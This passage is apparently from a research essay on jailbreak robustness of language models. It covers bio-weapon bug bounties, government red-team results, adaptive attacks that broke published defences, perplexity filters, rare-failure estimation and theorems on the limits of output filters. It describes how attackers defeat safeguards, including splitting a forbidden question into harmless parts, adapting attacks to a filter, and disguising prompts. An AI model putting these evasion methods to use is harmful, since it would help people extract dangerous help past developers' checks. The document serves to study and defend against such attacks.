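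Successful jailbreaks can also make the chatbot less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that one attack reduced its score from 74% to 49% and another reduced it to 32%. This loss of ability helps the defender, but the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that other attacks could weaken the model less.

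So the reply works for the attacker Anthropic had in mind, a novice who needs help with everything. It is much weaker for a trained chemist with one unsolved problem, and Willison's objection still applies in that case. Anthropic's practice partly reflects this, since the first bounty paid for partial successes and the later count of high-risk vulnerabilities includes attacks that answered only six of the eight questions. But for later campaigns the company reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gives participants less reason to report them.

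### Repairs after a jailbreak is found

A company that runs its own chatbot can change the filters at any time, an advantage the Go programs lacked because they stayed frozen while attackers trained against them. Anthropic describes watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. It can also add new kinds of attack to the training data. Since May 2025, it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found in public, such as on social media, as well as jailbreaks from invited participants.

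Some repairs are quick. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of requests about evading safety screening. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request in the set. Versions with all safeguards switched on had refused these requests throughout, so the classifiers would have protected users even without the repair.

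A repaired model should at least refuse every request in the test that exposed the problem, but that doesn't show it would refuse a slightly different set. KataGo learned to beat each particular ring attack and then lost to variations, and a patched filter could fail in the same way. A change to the design is a better sign. Anthropic's exchange classifier addressed a weakness shared by many attacks, and in later tests attackers found fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query.

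Repairs also depend on someone telling the developer. Bounty participants do so because they get paid, but a person who wants to build a weapon would keep quiet and avoid setting off the filters. Once the developer notices, it can stop further answers but can't take back those it has already given. A quick repair may be good enough for ordinary abuse, such as spam, but for a catastrophe that needs only one success, it helps only if the developer finds the weakness first or notices the attack before the attacker has collected all the steps.

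### OpenAI's bounties and government tests

OpenAI has run similar contests about biological weapons since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. The second prize partly meets Willison's objection, since it rewards combining partial jailbreaks. OpenAI offered the same prizes for GPT-5 that autumn, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also required the winning prompt to work without triggering moderation.

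In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts, but still allowed smaller awards for partial success. According to Cyber Security News (2026), participants could attack the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's application for programmers. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the contest a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

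OpenAI hasn't said in any of these announcements whether anyone has won. Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the contests for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, replies and findings. OpenAI has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and how many questions they answered wouldn't help an attacker, and Anthropic has done so. Without those numbers, the bounties may help OpenAI fix its models but give outsiders no evidence of how robust the models are. The larger prize isn't clear evidence of robustness either, because a company might raise a prize when nobody is winning or when it wants better attackers.

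The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which employs experts to attack models, often in cooperation with the developers, has published more discouraging results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse grew 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

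A 40-fold increase is much larger than the doubling that Redwood achieved with its story filter, but a serious attacker could still easily devote several hours of an expert's time to a jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher attributes the gains to deliberate investment in defences such as separate classifiers, not to models becoming more capable. Robustness also varied widely between subjects, companies and kinds of access. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests, but a good result in a biology bounty is little evidence of how well a model would resist other harmful requests, such as those for help with hacking.

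### Filters as a condition of release

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it believed more capable models required. Separately, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this was mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment.

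The passage that CyberScoop quotes does not specify which tests the classifiers failed, or whether someone found a new universal jailbreak. It came only ten months after Cunningham and colleagues described their system as ready for production. The two statements are compatible, because a more capable model can give more dangerous help each time a filter fails. A failure rate that Anthropic accepted for Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be too high for its successors, even if the filters have not become worse.

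## Can progress be measured when any input is allowed?

A company that holds back a model until its safeguards are good enough needs a way to tell whether they have improved. Supporters of restricted attacks say this requires a precisely defined problem, so that researchers can compare results and expose false claims. The history of defences for image classifiers only partly supports this view, because many published scores were badly wrong even though the problem was precisely defined.

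### Published defences that did not hold

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The inventors claimed their defences were robust against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

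All seven defences left gradient attacks without a useful gradient, so the search failed even though images that fool the classifier still existed. One defence converted pixel values into coarse steps, so a tiny change usually had no effect. Another resized each image at random, so a change that worked at one size might fail at the next. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth approximation and averaged over many random sizes, and the search worked again.

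Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one. The table shows three results from 2018 and one from 2020.

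| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values converted to steps, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image "purified" by a generative model first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Only the largest activations in each layer kept, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.16% |

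Many of the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. One defence combined four scores for each class, and its inventors had failed to break it by attacking all the components at once. Only one score had much influence, and an attack aimed at it, with a further step to get past a detector, reduced accuracy to 1%. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

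A precise problem does not guarantee reliable results, but it did allow the disputes to end in agreement. The team contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences. All but one group replied, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

### When a stronger attacker does worse

Sometimes a paper's own results show that its test was too weak. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence scores better against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. This cannot be a real property of the defence, because the more powerful attacker could copy the weaker one. For example, a white-box attacker can ignore the model's internals and use a black-box attack.

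The inventors of the defence that converted pixels to steps reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against a black-box one. Write *R* for the accuracy under the best possible attack and *R̂* for the accuracy under the attack that somebody actually ran. Then

$$R_{\text{white}} \;\le\; R_{\text{black}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{black}} = 67\% \;<\; \hat{R}_{\text{white}} = 80\%$$

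The first step holds because the white-box attacker has every option the black-box attacker has, and the second because no actual attack can beat the best possible one. So the white-box score was at least 13 points too high, and a careful reader could have worked this out without running any attack. The real error was much larger. Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the steps.

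Several related signs can suggest that a defence was tested with too weak an attack. An attack with one step shouldn't beat an attack with many, and random guessing shouldn't find errors that a gradient search misses. Raising the limit on the change should also raise the success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no limit. One of the thirteen later defences had an implausibly high reported accuracy of nearly 40% when every pixel value could change by half its full range. With that much freedom, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

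A test may be weak even when none of these signs appears, so *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check on the attack itself. Researchers alter the defended classifier so that it is certain to make errors within the limit, then see whether the attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure against the original classifier is little evidence that the classifier is robust. The planted errors must be rare enough that random guessing would usually miss them.

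Hardness inversion requires only two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can. It doesn't depend on small changes, so researchers can also look for it in tests of chatbots.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks became much harder to judge when it moved from image classifiers to language models. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for the simpler problem of image classifiers.

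They say first that the new problems are less clearly defined. People disagree about what is harmful, and it can take an expert even to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has gained nothing.

The problems are also harder to solve. On images, automated search finds stronger attacks than people do, and defenders can train on them. On text, Rando and his co-authors say, people still find stronger attacks than programs do, so defenders can't generate the strongest ones automatically. Nobody can certify a defense either, when neither the harm nor the set of attacks has a formal definition.

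Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies. A defence with a filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both fail to flag the same harmful replies. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second laboratory may unknowingly test a different system.

The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the choice of defence. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared several judges with their labels. Llama 3 70B missed 6% of the successful jailbreaks with one set of instructions and 42% with another. Changing the judge's instructions could therefore lower an attack's measured success rate by more than a third.

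Defences for language models have also begun to fail as image defences did. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve published defences they tested, although the original tests had mostly found very few successful attacks.

Some of these difficulties come from vague definitions of harm rather than from allowing any input. The Go experiments had a clear measure of success even though the attacker could make any legal move. Rando and colleagues note that prompt injection often has a clear goal too, such as getting a model to send an email without permission, so researchers can measure success directly. They add that realistic test environments for this are expensive to build. Nobody can thoroughly search an open set of inputs, so a good score may only reflect a poor search, but that was already true of the broken image defences. A clear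 definition of failure seems to matter more for measurement than a tight limit on the attacker.

### What the critics recommend

The 2025 version of the paper said that the problems were getting harder. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 under a new title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The abstract makes the weaker claim that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

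The recommendations are also milder than the title. Rando and colleagues accept both finding real security weaknesses and understanding models better as reasons for this research, and want researchers to state which one each paper serves. Demonstrating that people can misuse a deployed model may be worthwhile even if nobody can measure "harmfulness" precisely. Research aimed at understanding should concentrate on formal, well-defined sub-problems, as work on norm-bounded changes did. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

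Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reach much the same view in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They attribute the slow progress on images partly to researchers pursuing better scores without rigorous, standardised tests. They want the field to divide its work on language models into parts it can measure and reproduce. Two of the group, Xhonneux and Casper, had already tried restricted attacks inside language models.

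No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but Rando and colleagues respond to four objections themselves. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They don't really dispute this, and it is compatible with their complaint, because progress on real problems can still be measured badly.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. A classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, but a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. One reply is that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that a user can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts.

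A third view is that companies can make failures rare enough with several layers of safeguards. According to the paper, this does protect users, but outsiders can't properly test a system whose parts are secret.

The last objection is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. Rando and his co-authors agree about typical attacks but say that the worst case has hardly improved, since most models still give harmful answers to someone. The new title goes too far, because the UK's AI Security Institute has measured some progress. It reported a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to attack a model, though that doesn't make the model secure.

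### Limits on what the attacker can spend

That result suggests a way to measure robustness without restricting the input. Testers let attackers submit anything, but limit or record the queries, computing power or expert hours they use. Testers can then compare two defences by how much of these resources attackers need to break each one.

Athalye and colleagues object to artificially limiting an attacker's computing power. If it takes one second to fool one classifier and ten seconds to fool another, they say, the second is no more robust. An experiment by Boreiko and colleagues, who attacked a small Llama model behind different filters that block improbable prompts, illustrates the problem. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests both with a filter based on simple word counts and with filters that used the model's own probabilities, but the second kind took about 4.5 times as much computation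 to beat. A test with a low enough limit on computation would have made the second kind of filter look safer, although neither stopped more attacks in the end.

The objection is strongest when an attack takes little effort. Modern encryption also relies on attackers having limited computing power. Anyone could break it with enough time, but the time needed is far beyond what any attacker has. A model that can be jailbroken in several hours has nowhere near that much protection. The delay may still deter a spammer who needs thousands of quick successes, so testing with a fixed limit on effort is informative if the tester knows how much effort the real attacker could make. Reporting how the success rate rises with effort is better than picking one limit.

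Each measure of an attacker's effort also leaves something out. Counting queries misses the work done between them, as the phishing contest showed, and measuring computing power misses human ingenuity. Expert hours come closest to what a developer wants to know, but they depend on who the experts are, and an expert who has broken a system can't test it again as a newcomer. Even a few thousand hours without a success can rule out very little, as the bounties showed.

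### Limits on how improbable a prompt may be

To measure how improbable a prompt is, Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of books, websites, code and other text. For any eight tokens in a row, they calculate

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Here *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*ₙ₋₁) is the probability that token *w*ₙ follows the token before it, estimated from the counts. The result, called perplexity, is an average of how surprising the seven pairs are. If each token had a one-in-a-hundred chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. The limit is 38,276, a loose value chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

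This filter stopped nearly all the prompts from the two strongest of five automated methods when the attacks were left unchanged. Once the team adapted the attacks to the filter, the best one succeeded on 82% of requests on average across ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. Testing only the unchanged attacks could therefore have made the filter look like an excellent defence.

The common limit made it possible to compare attacks and models. The best attack still beat methods designed to write natural-sounding prompts, although people had assumed those methods would do better under such a rule. It also succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 8B (96%) than against the older Llama 2 7B (63%).

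The results also include small hardness inversions. Against one Llama model, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 2% of the time without the filter and 5% with it, even though a filter can only reduce the attacker's options. With 300 requests, the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the attack missed prompts that would have worked without the filter, and we can't infer much about the model from its low success rate.

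Low perplexity shows only that the wording is common. People writing ordinary English will nearly always stay within the limit, so it hardly restricts the human attackers whom Rando and colleagues consider the most effective. The tests also covered only automated attacks that send a single message. The filter works poorly in some languages, rejecting 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. A stricter limit kept the best attack's success rate to about 25% against Llama 2 7B, but it would also have blocked around 5% of ordinary text.

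### Estimates of failures too rare to see

Even in the standard game on images, robust accuracy is an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% doesn't show which images are easiest to attack. When one failure would be catastrophic, a developer needs to know about the extreme cases, which ordinary testing may never produce.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to estimate

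$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\big]$$

where *M* is the model, *D* specifies how often each input occurs, and *C* is a formal rule that equals 1 when the output is a failure. They work at ARC, Christiano's research organisation. For their experiments, they used tiny language models with one to four layers and treated the choice of one particular token as the failure. They learned the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and selected tokens with a chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then got a budget of only 65,536 runs.

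Importance sampling was the more accurate approach. The researcher draws inputs from a different distribution where failures are common, and corrects for the difference by giving each input less weight. Suppose a tenth of these inputs cause a failure, and each failing input is 100,000 times as common as usual. The estimate is then 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million.

This works only if a search can find inputs that make the model fail, and adversarial training has the same limitation. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a method that needs no such input. It splits the model's final activations on each ordinary input into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. This turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true, and it was less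 accurate than importance sampling.

They still think such methods are promising, and give the example of a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. If developers could estimate the probability of harmful behaviour in a similar way, they could train a model to fail less often without finding an input that makes it fail.

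In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found two problems with this work. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a deployed model. Importance sampling also often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which could give a developer false confidence. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that recombines activations could be better because it tends to overestimate.

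A real catastrophe would involve a long answer or a series of actions, not one token. A more basic problem is that the estimate applies to a specified mix of inputs, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

Other researchers have applied the idea to full-length answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer.

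Such a test needs an extremely reliable judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would report that a perfectly safe model gave harmful answers to 63% of requests. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, since it found that the safest of the five models gave harmful answers to only 18% of requests. To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

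Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries. For each query, they measure the probability *p* of a harmful output and convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with *p*. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the line

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

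where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set. In tests on requests about dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

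Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Neither assumption is safe for long. Angell and his co-authors found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and an attacker would look for the wording that raises it most. The forecasts can help a developer plan for a hundred times more traffic of a familiar kind, but preparing for an attacker who studies the system first still requires people or programs to attack the system.

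## Are there limits to robustness against every input?

A chatbot that gives the same refusal to every message is safe against every input, so any proof that safety is impossible must assume that the system stays useful in some way. The main proofs also make assumptions about what the model can do, what its safeguards can observe, and what resources those safeguards have. A developer may be able to change some of these conditions.

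### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here ℙ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the share of the bad part, ℙ₋, before anyone has typed a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score *B* between −1 and +1. The bad part must average γ (gamma), a negative number, or lower after any prompt. The main theorem states that some prompt *s*\* then brings the whole model's average score almost down to γ:

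$$B_{\mathbb{P}}(s^*) < \gamma + \epsilon, \qquad |s^*| = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\Big)$$

The length |*s*\*| is measured in sentences, ε is the remaining gap, and β measures how clearly each sentence shows which part produced it. This means that if training makes a behaviour rare but leaves it in the model, a long enough prompt can bring it back.

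Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in that part's favour by roughly *e*^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, three sentences make the bad part more likely than the other part. Making the behaviour rarer helps little, because the number of sentences needed depends on the logarithm of α. With β still at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a length of 1,000 sentences only if α is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰. If the system writes a million replies and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs fewer than three extra sentences.

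The values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models imply prompts of about one to seven sentences. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers used specially trained models as stand-ins, and they tested traits such as agreeableness rather than dangerous knowledge. They found that β was about five times higher in a model trained on human feedback than in one without such training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

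The theorem applies only if a fixed share of the model's writing stays bad as the text gets longer. A model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever the prompt, does not meet this condition, and no prompt can raise that rate. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) takes the theorem to mean that reducing bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety. That is too broad unless the theorem's other conditions also hold. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not a separate filter that can withhold its replies.

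### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters that block text because of what it means. Their first argument applies Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs. Let 𝒫 be a set of permitted behaviours that some programs show and others do not. Then

$$\{\langle M\rangle : L(M)\in\mathcal{P}\}\ \text{is undecidable}$$

where ⟨*M*⟩ is the code of a program and *L*(*M*) is its behaviour. In other words, no procedure can read any program whatsoever and always say correctly whether it will behave acceptably. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it cannot prove safe, although it would then block many harmless ones.

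Their second theorem does apply to texts of limited length:

$$P \in \{\emptyset,\ \Sigma^n\}$$

A filter's set of permitted replies, *P*, must be either empty or equal to Σⁿ, the set of all replies up to *n* tokens long. The proof assumes that the model can put its reply into any form the user specifies, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in any form from which the user can recover it. A filter that receives only the reply then cannot tell an innocent text from a disguised forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover filters that combine several sources of information. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with its prompt, is one such filter.

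Reading the prompt doesn't solve their third problem, which is that harmless parts can make a harmful whole. They write a forbidden text as

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\})$$

where each part *e* is permissible and *S* is the structure that joins them. If a user asks for the parts in separate conversations, a filter that judges each conversation alone never receives *w*. In the extreme case the parts are single letters, but someone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The danger therefore depends on how much the parts teach the user.

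Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how far the replies raise an attacker's confidence in the forbidden answer:

$$\text{leak} = p_{\text{after}} \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If confidence rises from 25% to 90%, the leak is about 1.15. When each reply leaks at most ε on average, *k* replies leak at most *k*ε, plus a term that allows for connections between the replies. A developer can enforce the limit by withholding replies at random. If the most revealing reply would leak an amount *L*, the system gives its real reply with probability

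$$t = \min(\epsilon/L,\ 1)$$

and its usefulness falls to the same fraction *t*. Suppose *L* is 1, the extra term is zero, and the developer wants 100 replies to leak no more than 1 in total. The system can then answer only one question in a hundred.

A more selective defence could do better, but a further theorem shows that under any defence of this kind, users can still learn a lot only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants to know. The restriction might hardly affect a poet, but a toxicologist could lose most of the model's value.

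### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that has much less computing power than the model it guards. For any sufficiently varied source *G* of innocent prompts, they prove that there is a model *M*′ and a source *G*′ of harmful prompts such that every filter *F* much faster than *M*′ satisfies

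$$\Pr_{x\sim G}[F\text{ accepts }x] \;\approx\; \Pr_{x\sim G'}[F\text{ accepts }x]$$

A filter that lets innocent prompts through will therefore let the harmful ones through about as often. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The filter cannot run enough computation to uncover what the prompt means, but the model can.

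The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may seem contrived, but they argue that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, and that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones. In 2016, for example, attackers used such a weakness to steal over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. Their argument is good for a regulator who has to deal with unknown models, but weaker for a company guarding a model it trained itself.

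A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, even filters that use more computing than the model. But the proof uses a measure of harm constructed for the purpose, and judging harm by that measure can take far longer than any filter can run. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are "trivial to construct" if harm is easy to recognise. The result is therefore most worrying for subtle, long-term harm, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, and much less so for a narrow catastrophe that people can recognise at once.

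The later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes an even broader claim. Both go beyond the theorems, which concern specially constructed models and filters without access to a model's internals. Anthropic's linear probe reads the model's activations, so it benefits from computation the model has already done. The proofs neither rule out a low-compute safeguard of this kind nor show that it will work.

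Newer results have similar limits. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet two different requirements, one for harmful inputs and one for benign ones. The proof relies on a kind of smooth function whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere. It rules out an exact fit, but a model might still come close enough to both requirements for practical purposes. Nayebi argues in conference slides that no general filter can decide whether every agent is safe in every environment, and recommends repeated audits that need only a manageable amount of computing.

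### Removing, abstaining and containing

A developer can try to escape these results by removing the harmful capability or by letting the system abstain.

| Obstacle | Removing the capability | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| A long prompt revives a rare behaviour | Works, because α is zero | Works if a separate safeguard reliably withholds the reply |
| A filter receives only the reply | Works for content the model cannot produce | Works only if every user gets the same reply |
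| Harmless parts make a harmful whole | Works only if the useful parts go too | Reduces the leak and the usefulness together |
| A filter is much faster than the model | Works, because no prompt can produce the harm | Blocks innocent prompts about as often as harmful ones |

Removal is the most complete way around these limits, but the theorems don't show how to achieve it. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, point out that much safety training only changes how likely each output is. If training multiplies an output's positive probability by another positive number, the output remains possible. In their experiments, measured harm fell as filters were allowed more queries, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence, because they identified harm by keywords, which can also flag harmless text. Removal could also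 take out useful knowledge, since the dangerous parts of chemistry overlap with the useful ones, and a model that is good at science might work out what its developers had removed.

Abstaining can provide a real guarantee if several models are available. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their method works as follows:

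1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a reply.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to write that reply.
3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the reply fails, start again. After *R* failures, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the third writes a reply that it had a 3% chance of writing, and each safe model had a chance of 0.001%, the method accepts the reply only about once in a thousand times. For every possible set *U* of unsafe replies, the final risk *q*(*U*) satisfies

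$$q(U) \le R\,A_s(U)$$

where *A*ₛ(*U*) is the average risk of the *s* safest models. If those models each have a one-in-a-million risk and *R* is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000 per prompt. Nobody has to define harm in advance, because the bound holds for every *U*. This does not contradict the theorems about filters, because the method uses the models' own probabilities and does not just inspect their replies.

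Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker against jailbreaks, because one jailbreak often works on many models and can make them all unsafe at once. Safe models may also word their replies so differently that the method nearly always abstains. A larger *R* reduces abstention but raises the risk, and Kalai and colleagues proved that their method achieves the best possible tradeoff between the two. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a liveness property, which in distributed computing is a guarantee that a system keeps making progress.

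A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and limit what they achieve. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, which let a system process untrusted text without giving that text any power over sensitive tools or data. If an assistant reads a hostile web page but has no permission to send email, the page cannot make it send one. The theorems still hold, but a successful attack does less damage. Access controls work well for limiting actions but do little about dangerous information, which the attacker keeps once the model has revealed it.

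### Whether a model can simply not act

These results seem to conflict with the hope that a capable model can avoid an obvious catastrophe by doing nothing. Christiano's 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes* states a formal version of this hope as an assumption:

$$\exists \pi\ \forall E:\quad C(\tau(\pi,E)) = 0$$

The assumption is that some policy, or way of behaving, π exists for which the record τ of what happens contains no catastrophe in any environment *E*. A commenter objected that this is a strong assumption, because if *C* depends only on outcomes, some environment could produce the catastrophe whatever the system did. The essay largely avoids this problem by counting a record as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. Doing nothing would then usually be safe, and the harder aim is to perform as well as the best policy that never makes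 such a decision.

The essay also argues that adversarial training would work in principle if developers could search every possible environment for catastrophes. That search takes exponential time, so a safe and useful policy may exist even though nobody can find it or confirm that it is safe.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to models that retain a badly behaved part, and Ball and colleagues' theorems show that some models can defeat outside filters. Neither implies that every capable model has an input that makes it cause a catastrophe.

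They do conflict if developers restrain a model only by making harmful actions less likely. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes refusal in current models as "fail-open", meaning that the model complies when a jailbreak disables part of the refusal mechanism. Inaction is not the default for these models. The paper proposes training several independent refusal mechanisms, so that the others still work when one fails.

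A model also has to recognise a catastrophe to refrain from causing it. Robustness against every input is therefore most plausible for malign failures, which require competence. It is least plausible when someone who already has the other parts of a dangerous answer asks a chatbot an innocent-looking question to get the rest.

### Limits that a developer can enforce

The theorems suggest that unrestricted research cannot provide a general guarantee, using only outside tests and filters that need little compute, that a model with a harmful ability will never use it, whatever the input. Researchers can still try to make failures rarer, harder to cause or less damaging, or to estimate how likely they are, as in Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

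The theorems don't justify research on small changes either, since a certificate for small changes doesn't cover other inputs. But guarantees need assumptions, and research on restricted attacks can identify which ones are enough. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), for example, gives a probabilistic certificate for a jailbreak defence that adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The certificate depends on an assumption about how easily small random edits disrupt an attack, and an attacker can look for prompts that violate this assumption.

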